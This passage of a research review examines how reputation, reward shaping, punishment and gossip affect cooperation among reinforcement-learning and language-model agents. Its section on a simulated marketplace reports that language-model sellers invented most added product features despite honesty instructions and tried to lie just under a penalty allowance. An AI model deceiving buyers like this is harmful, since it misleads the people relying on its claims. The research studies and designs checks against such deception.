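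This was an easy test of reputation because the same two agents stayed together for 200 rounds. An agent's label depends on its last act, which from the second round on was towards the partner now reading the label. The label therefore worked much like personal memory, and the result provides little evidence about cooperation between strangers.

### What happened when agents misread the game

In the main experiments, each agent saw f with a random error whose standard deviation was 2. A true value of 1.5 appeared to be below 1 about 40% of the time and above 2 another 40%. The table gives the share of choices in which agents contributed.

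| True f | f known, no help | f uncertain, no help | Reputation | Bonus | Both | Self-interested benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 36% | 37% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% | 77% |

The four columns before the benchmark are for uncertain f. The benchmark is a calculation of how often an agent with no reputation and no bonus would contribute if it used its noisy reading as well as possible. The agent gets back 2f for its 4 coins, so it should contribute when it expects f to be above 2. Since f is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5, it should contribute whenever the reading is above 2.

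Unaided agents contributed at most about half as often as would have served their own interest. Reputation brought them close to that benchmark but not above it, even at f = 1.5, where a good reputation should have given them an extra reason to contribute. Reputation may therefore have corrected a failure to learn rather than led agents to sacrifice anything for their reputation.

The bonus raised contributions slightly above the benchmark in every game, including the one where each contribution costs the pair 2 coins. The imagined payoff is calculated from the agent's noisy reading of f, so an agent that mistakes 0.5 for 3 gets a bonus for a contribution that loses the pair money. The central rule that assigned the labels always used the true f. Orzan and colleagues attribute the high contributions to the bonus's 90% weight, far above the one third that the running example requires.

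A contribution changes the pair's total by 4f − 4 coins, which is −2, 0, 2 and 10 in the four games. Measured in coins rather than contributions, agents with neither reputation nor the bonus achieved about 35% of the possible gain, agents with reputation 56%, agents with the bonus 67% and agents with both 72%. An agent that always contributed, regardless of f, would have achieved 83%.

Orzan and colleagues also added fixed agents that always follow the norm. When these made up 90% of the population, agents with reputation alone contributed 45% of the time at f = 0.5, where contributing is wasteful. Adding the bonus reduced this to 13%, but it also reduced contributions at f = 1.5 from 98% to 81%.

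### Ratings that rescale the reward

Unlike the introspective bonus, LR2, the method Song and colleagues compared with COOPER, uses other agents' opinions to determine how much of its reward an agent keeps. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) tested LR2 on 400 agents in a grid, each playing with its four nearest neighbours.

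An LR2 agent learns both how to act and how to rate each neighbour from 0 to 1. Its own reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives. As before, β is the share of its reward that doesn't depend on reputation, so with β = 0.6 an agent keeps 60% of its reward at a reputation of 0 and all of it at a reputation of 1.

Agents learn to rate their neighbours much as LIO agents learn to reward others. After the neighbours have adjusted to their ratings, the rater plays again, compares its results with each neighbour against the average, and changes its ratings to improve its own reward. The published formula sums this comparison over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the program presumably treats each neighbour separately. A penalty for disagreeing with other raters keeps ratings roughly aligned. Cooperation was highest when this penalty had a small weight, 0.2. Weighting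 it equally with the reward was harmful when the temptation to refuse was strongest.

Ren and colleagues raised the temptation to refuse cooperation, T, in small steps. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who refuse get 0 each. When only one cooperates, the refuser gets T and the cooperator gets −0.33.

| Temptation T | Cooperation at β = 0.5 | Cooperation at β = 0.6 | Cooperation at β = 0.7 |
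|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 98% | 82% | 15% |
| 1.33 | 98% | 55% | 4% |
| 1.35 | 98% | 33% | 0% |
| 1.37 | 92% | 15% | 0% |

A short calculation shows why raising T by just 0.07 has such a large effect. Refusers ended up with reputations close to 0, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 even at the highest T. Consider an agent at the edge of a cooperative cluster, with three neighbours that cooperate and one that refuses. With β = 0.6, it earns 2.67 by cooperating and keeps 90% of it, or 2.40. If it refuses, it earns 3T and keeps 60%, which is 2.34 at T = 1.30 and 2.47 at T = 1.37. Refusing becomes the better choice above about T = 1.34, so clusters of cooperators break up from the edges.

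The same calculation fits the other two columns. With β = 0.5, the agent does better by cooperating throughout, and with β = 0.7 it does better by refusing even at T = 1.30. The developer's choice of β therefore affected the result more than the temptation did.

### Seeing a reputation without being paid for it

Ren and colleagues also ran a version in which agents rated each other and saw the ratings, but kept their whole reward regardless. This is the most direct comparison of the two remedies, because nothing else about the agents changes. In a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, the agents that only saw reputations cooperated 95% of the time, and LR2 agents cooperated 100% of the time. With b = 1.3 and c = 0.3, the agents that only saw reputations never cooperated, while LR2 agents cooperated 98% of the time.

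The second game still has a benefit more than four times the cost, so the basic condition requires δq to be only about 0.23. The trouble may be that each agent chooses a single act for all four neighbours, so it can't refuse one with a bad reputation without also refusing the other three. A rating that cuts one agent's reward doesn't have this problem. The comparison shows that the added reward matters in this grid, but it understates what reputation could do if agents could treat each neighbour differently.

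The learned ratings added surprisingly little compared with image scoring. LR2 reached 82% cooperation at T = 1.30 and 15% at T = 1.37, and replacing its learned ratings with image scoring gave 80% and 11%. Simple standing gave 52% and 37%, so it did better than LR2 at the highest temptation. Stern judging produced no cooperation.

This nearly reverses the theoretical ranking. The results suggest that these scores also rescaled the reward, which would explain the reversal. A bad score would then reduce the reward by itself, so nobody would have to refuse bad partners, which is where image scoring normally fails. Stern judging requires agents to help good neighbours and refuse bad ones, which is impossible when they must choose one act for both.

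### Whether this is still a reputational incentive

LR2 agents see each other's reputations and may respond to them, as a reputational incentive requires. But their ratings would affect a refuser's reward even if every neighbour kept helping it. With four cooperating neighbours, β = 0.6 and T = 1.30, a refuser earns 5.20 in the game itself and a cooperator earns 4. After rescaling, the refuser's reward is 3.12 and the cooperator's is about 3.60.

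LR2 is therefore mainly an embedded reward incentive, and a reputation system sets its size. The agent gives up 1.20 of actual payoff because its developer has changed its reward. Nobody receives the reward an agent loses by refusing, so the rating isn't a payment between agents.

The distinction matters when agents have different owners, because the ratings don't affect an agent whose owner hasn't added them to its reward. Ren and colleagues found that at T = 1.30, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when 10% of agents ignored the ratings, and to zero when 30% did. An ordinary reputation system also works less well when partners ignore reputations, but in such a system an agent that ignores its own bad reputation still loses other agents' help.

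Cooperation under LR2 also depends on how agents are matched. It was at most 1% when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four, and 99% at every T tested when agents met one random partner at a time.

### A dislike of contributing less than others

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, wrote a concern for reputation into the reward and compared the resulting agents with people. Both played a five-player version of Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river. Besides the apples it collects, each agent receives

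−α × max(group average − own cleaning, 0) − β × max(own cleaning − group average, 0)

where α is about 2.7 and β about 0.18. This has the same form as inequity aversion, but compares contributions instead of payoffs. Suppose one agent has cleaned 5 units and the other four have cleaned none. The average is 1, so each of the four loses 2.7, while the one who did the work is 4 units ahead and loses 0.72.

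Cleaning one unit less than the average lowers an agent's reward 15 times as much as cleaning one unit more, so when one agent cleans, the others have a strong incentive to clean too. If nobody cleans, though, every agent is exactly average and none is penalized, so the added reward doesn't rule out universal refusal. Some agent has to start cleaning by chance or for the apples.

The 120 human participants played in groups of five and were paid half a penny per point. Each group played seven rounds in which members could tell each other apart and track contributions, and seven in which members were largely indistinguishable. When people were identifiable, they cleaned more and their groups collected more apples. They also took turns at the river more often instead of dividing it into personal territories. Groups that took more turns tended to earn more.

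The agents differed between the two conditions in the same ways. They cleaned more when contributions were visible, which is unsurprising because McKee and colleagues had rewarded them for keeping up with others. The reward had no term for turns or territories, so the match on those is better evidence for the model. A plausible explanation is that an agent goes to the river when it has fallen behind and returns to the orchard once it has contributed more than the others.

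The experiment can't establish that people cleaned more because they cared about their reputations. Players could spend 4 points to fine another player 40, and free riders are much easier to fine when players can recognise them. The same five people also stayed together for all seven rounds of a condition, which gave them reasons to repay one another. Someone who cared only about points might have cleaned more for either reason. Adding a concern for reputation was enough to produce the pattern in the agents, but other incentives might produce it too.

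### Paying agents to punish

Fines work only if somebody is willing to impose them. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested whether the prospect of a good reputation would lead agents to punish others even when doing so reduced their own reward.

Five deep Q-network agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. An agent's reputation rose by 1 when it cooperated, fell by 1 when it refused, rose by 2 when it punished a refuser, and fell by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In some versions, agents chose their partners by reputation, so popular agents played more games.

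Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. Agents who punished a refuser got 7 back in one version of the rewards, for a net loss of 3, and 12 back in the other, for a net gain of 2. With the net loss, no population learned to punish and cooperation collapsed, even when agents could choose partners by reputation. With the net gain, every population learned to cooperate, including those with random partners.

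Only the payment changed between the two versions, so it caused the difference in results. The payment was also an outside subsidy, since the target lost only 3 and at least 9 of the punisher's 12 had to come from elsewhere.

The results are weaker evidence against reputation. In Pal and Hilbe's model, agents keep rewarding cooperation because others can learn whether they do. Here, a single number combined cooperating with punishing, so agents couldn't tell from it whether a partner would punish them. Choosing partners by reputation also didn't help much while everyone was refusing, because agents gained little from extra games with refusers.

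Dasgupta and Musolesi also removed punishment and partner choice, leaving agents with only reputations and their memory of the previous move. All the agents ended up refusing to cooperate. But the reputation score was a lifetime total, so a single refusal lowered a score of 100 by 1%. The score also shared image scoring's flaw of penalising agents for refusing to cooperate with bad partners.

Agents could punish their own partner, an agent in someone else's game, or both. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated most but had the lowest total reward. Punishing an agent that refuses to cooperate reduces the total by 1, because the subsidy offsets most of the loss, while punishing a cooperator reduces it by 13.

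Agents that punished only their own partners had the highest total reward, though they cooperated slightly less. Early on, they met many agents that refused to cooperate, and so they learned to punish almost only those agents. In populations with third-party punishment, cooperation spread quickly, and Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that agents saw too few refusers to learn whom to punish.

The simulation decided which punishments were justified. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky and colleagues, 2023) instead studies agents that learn a group's norms from sanctions everyone can see. Altmann and colleagues describe these agents as rewarding or penalising each other according to known patterns of group behaviour. This removes the need for a central judge, but it also lets agents learn to enforce whatever the group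 happens to punish.

### When the size of the rewards changes

If the cost of punishing rose to 20, a subsidy of 12 would fail for the same reason as MATE's fixed tokens. Altmann and colleagues argue that most methods of peer payment have this weakness, and that rewards often change in practice because of faulty sensors, new specifications or shifting demand.

One demonstration uses a two-player prisoner's dilemma whose rewards are rescaled without changing which outcomes each player prefers. LIO agents, which learn how much reward to give each other, cooperated well at the original scale but not after the change. The incentives they had learned suited the old rewards, and they needed time and experience to learn new ones. Inequity-averse agents, whose inequity aversion was already set too low for the original game, also failed after the change.

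DRIVE's exchange of reward differences, which avoids this problem, has three steps:

1. An agent whose result is at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average over the current training period and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

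If Ana keeps helping and Ben keeps refusing, Ben sends his 3, and Ana, who has averaged −1, answers with −4. This produces the swap of payoffs described earlier, provided that Ana sends nothing herself, since she is doing worse than she expected. With payoffs ten times larger, her answer would be −40. Because the answer uses Ana's average, Ben isn't penalised when she has a single unlucky round. In a larger group, the neighbour doing worst gives the lowest answer, so one badly exploited agent is enough to penalise Ben.

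Reputation alone doesn't need this kind of adjustment, because b and c affect the condition δqb ≥ c only through their ratio. Methods that mix reputation with reward are less robust to changes in the scale of rewards. In McKee and colleagues' agents, the weight on cleaning is fixed in advance, so it would count for a tenth as much if each apple were worth ten points instead of one.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action LR2 favors, but adding or subtracting the same amount can. Suppose β = 0.6 and everyone else helps. In the running example, an agent with a perfect reputation gets 2 for helping, and one with the worst reputation gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for refusing. If every payoff falls by 4, the helper gets −2 and the refuser gets (3 − 4) × 0.6 = −0.6. The dilemma is the same, but a bad reputation now reduces the agent's losses.

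### Why the comparisons tend to favour added rewards

Added rewards usually produced more cooperation than reputation alone in Orzan and colleagues' uncertain games, the grid experiments and the punishment experiments. The main exception was the table-based learners that knew f.

The size of the incentive doesn't explain this pattern. At f = 1.5, Orzan and colleagues' bonus makes contributing better by 1.7. A good reputation that every partner acted on would make it better by 0.99 × 3 − 1, or 1.97. But the bonus works before any partner has learned to respond to reputations. This helps a developer training a new population, but matters much less if the agents are joining a community that already responds to reputations.

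The tests also measure success mainly by how often agents cooperate, which favors a method that rewards cooperation directly. Orzan and colleagues' agents wasted coins in games where they should have refused to cooperate, and the most cooperative punishers earned the least. A fairer comparison would count payoffs in the original game, give both remedies the same information and let agents refuse one partner at a time. It would also include agents whose owners had declined the added reward, since cooperation under LR2 fell by more than half when only one agent in ten was of this kind.

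## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model can read the rules and reason about them before its first move, whereas a simulated learner may need thousands of rounds to discover that a good reputation increases its rewards. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models will protect their reputations when prompted only to maximise their own points.

Two early experiments couldn't settle whether language-model agents cooperate out of self-interest, to protect their reputations. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had copies of the same model play a donation game with each other and showed each agent some of what its partner had recently done. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, gave a population of language-model agents a reputation system. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk,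 Judge, Cooperate*, object that the first game had a fixed end, so cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, and that the second population included altruistic agents from the start. Agents in either experiment could therefore have cooperated for other reasons.

### Six models in four dilemmas

The broadest comparison is by Tewolde and colleagues, who tested reputation alongside three other mechanisms. Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts used neutral labels such as A0 and A1 for the actions, to discourage the models from reciting familiar strategies. The models played four games:

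- **Prisoner's dilemma:** This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus one point for each player.
- **Public goods game:** Three players each decide whether to contribute 1 point. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and splits them equally, so contributors get back only half of their own point.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each player gains by going one below the other, which pushes both down to 2.
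- **Trust game:** An investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

In the repetition condition, the same players stayed together. In the reputation conditions, players changed partners every round and saw a history of their new partner's games. This history included either only the partner's own games or also the earlier games of the partner's past partners, and so on. In all these conditions, the history went back three rounds, and the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round (δ = 0.8).

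Under mediation, players could let a program with a publicly known plan choose for them. For example, the program might cooperate if both players delegated and refuse to cooperate if only one did. Under contracts, players could agree on payments for particular actions. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

### What each mechanism achieved

Tewolde and colleagues scale the results so that 0 is the payoff when no one cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everyone does. The single-game columns show their reported average payoffs on the same scale.

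| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
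| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

With no mechanism to encourage cooperation, nearly all the models almost never cooperated. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game.

Reputation raised cooperation in three of the games, but by less than any other mechanism did, and it made no difference in the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whenever the investor cooperates, even if the partner keeps everything. The high score of 0.67 therefore shows that many investors handed over their money, but not how many got a fair share back.

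### What the theorem covers

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs, though repetition and reputation also require a high enough δ. Everyone refusing to cooperate remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

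For reputation, the theorem applies only to the fuller version, and only if the history has no cut-off. Suppose Carla sees that Ana refused to cooperate with Ben. To judge Ana, Carla needs to know whether Ben was in bad standing, which depends on whom Ben had refused and whether they deserved it. With a shorter record, she can't tell whether Ana's refusal was justified.

For the shorter version, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which can depend on threats that players wouldn't want to carry out. They prove nothing stronger for any version that cuts the history off after a few rounds, and every repetition and reputation condition in the experiment cut it off this way.

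In theory, the agents still had an incentive to cooperate. If everyone stops cooperating with an offender for the three rounds in which the offence stays visible, losing one point per round means an expected total loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who refuses to cooperate with a cooperator gains 1 point and loses 1.95. In the traveler's dilemma, a player who undercuts gains 1 and loses 5.9. In the trust game, a partner who keeps everything gains 10 and loses 11.7.

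The traveler's dilemma therefore had by far the strongest incentive, yet reputation had the least effect there. A bad record would have lowered a model's payoff enough to matter if others had responded to it, so a weak incentive doesn't explain what held the models back.

### Why the models made little use of reputations

Language-model agents often didn't trust partners with a good record. Tewolde and colleagues report that models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. The models refused to cooperate with 80–100% of partners who had just refused someone else.

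The incentive to cooperate depends on how differently partners treat cooperators and defectors. In a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, where partners look only at Ana's last act, cooperating benefits her only if it makes her next partner at least 63 percentage points more likely to cooperate. A population that reliably punishes defectors but is also suspicious of cooperators can easily fall short of that difference.

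The models' written reasoning is consistent with this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons models gave for their choices. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or future actions, a higher share than under any other mechanism. Arguments about returning good or bad treatment appeared occasionally under repetition but not under reputation. This is supporting evidence at best, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

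Games under reputation also tended to start badly. In the first round, when nobody had a record, all the models except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut their partners 50–100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, so their next partners saw a bad record. But GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also started badly under repetition in these two games, and repetition still did better. Changing partners probably made recovery harder, since an agent that switches to cooperating has to convince a new partner each time.

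Although theory favours the more detailed history, it scored lower than the less detailed one in all four games. The prompts presented the more detailed history as a tree of games within games, in which the same encounter sometimes appeared in several places. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that either the additional information or its presentation lowered the scores. Shortening the histories from three rounds to two raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, from 41% to 49% with the less detailed history and from 36% to 54% with the more detailed one.

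The models also had no rule for judging the histories they read, so two models could draw opposite conclusions from the same history, depending on whether they counted refusing a bad partner against an agent. Learning agents have used reputations best when a central rule assigned them. Tewolde and colleagues leave versions with an explicit assessment rule to future work. Their scores measure what models do with raw histories, and a system that replaced the tree with a label based on simple standing might do considerably better.

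The models could use a reputation history when cooperation was easier to justify. Tewolde and colleagues checked this with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too. Average payoffs, out of a possible 5, rose from 3.67 with no mechanism to 4.96 with the shorter reputation history, compared with 4.33 with contracts. In a stag hunt, a model needs the history only to predict what its partner will do, whereas in a social dilemma it must also expect future partners to reward it for passing up a gain.

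### More cooperation when the future is less likely

Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ, the probability of another round, in the prisoner's dilemma. With the shorter history, cooperation rose as δ fell, although it should become harder to sustain when another round is less likely. The score was 0.32 at δ = 0.9, 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.54 at 0.7. With the fuller history, the scores were 0.41, 0.36 and 0.47, which show no steady pattern.

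The scoring may explain much of this. Tewolde and colleagues played a fixed number of rounds and weighted each by the chance of reaching it, so a lower δ gives more weight to early rounds. Suppose 80% of choices are cooperative in the first round and the share falls by a fifth each round, whatever δ is. The weighted score is then

0.8 × (1 − δ) / (1 − 0.8δ),

which gives 0.29, 0.44 and 0.55 for the three values of δ. These are close to the scores with the shorter history, even though the imagined players behave identically in all three cases. Whether cooperation really declined like this is a guess, but it would fit the models' greater willingness to cooperate with partners who had no history. It would also explain why δ made no difference under repetition, where cooperation held up.

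### How fair the comparison is

Contracts had advantages in the experiment that they would often lack elsewhere. Every contract was binding once all players had signed it, and players could transfer any number of points. One contract in the sample prompts pays 18 points for an action in a game where only a few points are at stake. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that such transfers are often impossible, for instance when the thing at stake is worth more to its owner than to anyone else. Mediation similarly depended on a program that everyone trusted to follow its published plan.

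Contracts and mediators also require less of the group than reputation does. Even if six models propose six different contracts, the group needs only one good one. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time, and players then accepted the winning contract even more often. Once the contract was accepted, each model only had to recognize that cooperating gave a higher payoff. Under reputation, every model has to work out why cooperation makes sense and expect the others to have done the same.

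A group can also do well on average while one of its members loses. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, but Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point that everyone gets when nobody contributes. Claude had agreed to terms that left it worse off than having no contract. The results varied a lot between repetitions, so this may not be a stable trait of the model.

Only the other mechanisms went through an evolutionary test. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to models that earn more. All models started with equal shares, and a model's share grew when it earned more than the average. After 1,000 steps, the scores were above 0.99 for repetition, mediation and contracts, and 0.02 with no mechanism. Repetition's disadvantage disappeared once the weaker models had dropped out.

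The simulation needs a table of what each model earns against every other model. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't build one for reputation because partners change during every game. The gap between 0.32 and 0.80 therefore describes a mixed population before any adaptation. Selection might have raised cooperation under reputation too, but probably with different winners, since Qwen earned the most under both forms of reputation and the version of Gemini without reasoning, one of the best performers elsewhere, earned the least.

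Developers have since released more capable models than these six. That could change the ranking in either direction, because stronger reasoning makes it easier to identify both the value of a reputation and the opportunities to exploit others.

### Gossip in place of a history

Zhu and colleagues obtained far more cooperation by replacing the history with comments. In their main experiment, nine agents play a donation game in which helping gives the recipient b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the donor. Each pair meets once, so nobody can repay a partner directly. Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does. The recipient then posts a message of up to 150 words in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Everyone can read all the messages, and each donor consults them and its own memory before deciding whether to help.

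Zhu and colleagues gave the comparison group the same instructions for choosing actions but no messages, and told donors that nobody else would learn what they did. They told some groups that the game would go on indefinitely, although they stopped it after 36 encounters, and told others exactly when it would end. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | No gossip, no stated end | Gossip, no stated end | Gossip, known end |
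|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

The middle column is informative when compared with the first and last. GPT-4o Mini helped 96% of the time even when it knew when the game would end, so its 99% in the middle column is little evidence of an effect of reputation. DeepSeek's reasoning mode always helped when a reputation could benefit it and never helped when it couldn't, which is how a self-interested agent should behave.

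Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives while chat models tend to cooperate too much. The claim about reasoning models is well supported, but whether chat models cooperate too much depends on the model. DeepSeek's chat mode followed the incentives almost as closely as its reasoning mode did.

The 69% for Qwen is also misleading, because its results varied so much between runs that some must have ended close to full cooperation and others close to none. Gossip didn't always lead this model to the better of the two equilibria.

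In a version with only five agents and ten encounters, both partners chose at the same time. DeepSeek's reasoning mode still cooperated every time, but Llama's cooperation rate fell from 94% to 17% and Gemini's from 60% to 23%. Gossip also raised payoffs in an investment game and in a simulated market where sellers chose the quality of their goods.

### What the messages add

Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation when γ ≥ c/b. This is the basic condition for the case where every reputation is visible, with γ in place of δ. With b = 5 and c = 1, γ must be at least 0.2, and the main experiments used γ = 0.99.

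But the strategy in their proof punishes justified refusals, as image scoring does. Recipients report every refusal, and donors refuse anyone with such a report, so Ana loses her good standing by refusing an offender. The community can avoid this if readers check the public log to see whether the agent Ana refused had a bad record. Ana can also explain her refusal in a written message.

In the proof, recipients also have no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, since what Ben writes about Ana doesn't affect how others treat Ben. In practice, the models usually praised help. Reasoning models mostly criticised refusals, whereas chat models more often described them neutrally.

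Zhu and colleagues tested whether the wording of the messages mattered by replacing them with a 0 or a 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no shared understanding of which number meant "good". Q-learners faced the same coordination problem with unlabelled reputations. Even when the prompt explained the numbers, several models did worse than they had with full messages.

Gossip also withstood some forms of abuse. When one agent always refused to help and never posted anything, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and posted false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two attackers. The ordinary agents could compare the messages with their own experience and discount those that didn't match.

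These results are compatible with the low scores in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, because the two experiments differ in several ways. Helping gives the recipient five times what the helper gives up in one, and twice as much in the other. Zhu and colleagues report results for one model at a time, so an agent's partners probably reasoned as it did. Their agents could read judgements from the whole game, while Tewolde and colleagues' models had to form their own from three rounds of raw history. Nobody has varied these factors separately within one experiment, so the difference in results can't be attributed to gossip alone.

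### When the future counts for less

Zhu and colleagues also told the agents to discount future rewards more heavily. Cooperation generally fell as the discount factor γ fell, especially among the reasoning models, which considered γ in their written reflections. This is what theory predicts, and the opposite of what Tewolde and colleagues found with δ.

The calculation is easy for a model that expects others to respond to gossip. If everyone else helps agents in good standing, a donor that always helps gives up 1 now, gains 5γ in the next round, gives up γ² in the one after that, and so on. The total is

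(5γ − 1) / (1 − γ²).

This value is about 198 at γ = 0.99, 2 at γ = 0.5, and negative below γ = 0.2. A donor that refuses to give gets 0 if no one ever gives to it again.

In one reflection at γ = 0.99, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote that it had no history to go on and would not meet the same partner again, and concluded that helping brought no long-term gain. This reasoning was mistaken because it left out the fact that the partner was about to tell everyone else what the model did.

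### Penalising lies without knowing the truth

In both of these experiments, the information came from somebody who had seen what the agent did. An online marketplace often has to rely on complaints alone, and buyers may not realise that a seller lied to them. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using 30 language-model sellers that wrote listings for real products. Each seller saw only some of a product's true features and could invent others.

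Telling the sellers to be honest had little effect. When they were under pressure to win sales, 63–80% of the features they added were false, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction, and none worked reliably across all four models.

They then designed a penalty on the seller's rating r, which runs from 0 to 1. If D is the seller's complaint rate, the rating falls each round by

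s × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

and part of the lost rating comes back each round. Sellers with lower ratings sell less, so a lie that wins a sale now can cost sales later. The platform has to choose three numbers:

1. The allowance τ forgives complaints that even an honest seller would receive. The platform looks at the sellers with the fewest complaints, treats their rate as the level of mistaken complaints, and adds a margin. In the simulation, τ was about 0.075.
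2. The slope λ makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers check their claims less carefully and complain less when misled. Yang and colleagues set it at about 3.6, so the same excess of complaints costs a seller with a perfect rating 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest.
3. The strength s sets how harsh the penalty is overall.

The platform doesn't need to check any claims for this to work, but the method does rely on assumptions. The platform can't observe how often misled buyers stay silent, so Yang and colleagues had to assume the rate on which λ is based. The allowance τ works best when nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If every seller lies, even the lowest complaint rate includes justified complaints, so τ would leave some of the lying unpenalized.

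### What the penalty changed

The penalty protected buyers mainly by moving sales away from sellers with many complaints. Honest sellers kept all of their sales under it, compared with 91% under a strong penalty proportional to all complaints and 89% under the new penalty without its allowance. Yang and colleagues also compared the new penalty with three established ways of tracking complaints, and it gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

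Ratings alone did not make the sellers more honest. Sellers kept making up product features at nearly the same rate even as their ratings and sales fell. They changed their behavior only when Yang and colleagues added a note to the prompt after each fall in rating. The note, which didn't mention honesty, reminded the seller to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider anything it had done that might have lowered them.

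With the note, sellers stopped inventing features while their rating was falling but started again once it recovered. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the change lasted, and the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, the two models that lied most, by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini, and by 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Yang and colleagues argue that the sellers were protecting their sales rather than obeying an instruction. They point out that a neutral note added at the same moments had almost no effect, with or without the penalty. But they had no group that received the real note without a penalty, because the note appears only after a rating falls. A seller might have responded to the suggestion that it had done something wrong even if a low rating had not reduced its sales. The experiment shows that the penalty and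 the note work together, but not how much of the effect depends on lost sales.

Sellers might also try to lie only as much as the allowance permits. When Yang and colleagues told models to do this, the models lied too much, inventing 47–77% of the features they added, so their ratings collapsed. A seller that calculated perfectly could mislead about 2% of buyers without being penalized. That figure rises as complaints become less reliable, and the penalty stops working when liars receive hardly more complaints than honest sellers.

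### From prompted games to deployed agents

The sellers did not respond to falling sales, which points to a practical difference between prompted models and the learners in earlier simulations. A Q-learner adjusts automatically when its reward falls, but a lost sale can affect a language model's next choice only if the loss appears in its prompt and the model connects it with something it did. Even when every prompt explained the link between lies, ratings and sales, sellers often repeated the explanation in their reasoning and still invented about half of the features they added.

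Whoever deploys an agent partly determines whether it has a reputational incentive. The agent needs to see its own rating, remember what it did before the rating changed, and be prompted to reconsider. A marketplace controls the rating but usually not the agent's memory or prompting. An owner who wants more sales has a reason to supply both, provided the penalty makes lying unprofitable for the owner too.

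Prompted games are most useful for comparing conditions with the same model and the same instructions. Zhu and colleagues' finding that several models help only when gossip can affect their future is convincing because it rests on such a comparison. The percentages are less likely to carry over to deployed agents. A game's prompt states the payoffs, the chance of another round and what others will see, and instructs the model to care only about its points. A deployed agent has to estimate most of these facts, usually while following other instructions from its owner.

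The tests also use models as their developers released them. Tewolde and colleagues list agents with special training or additional software as a subject for future work. Such agents could be better at tracking reputations or at exploiting those who trust them. Owners can also replace agents that do badly. Tewolde and colleagues' evolutionary test imitates this pressure, but it has not yet been run for reputation.

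## Experiments with people

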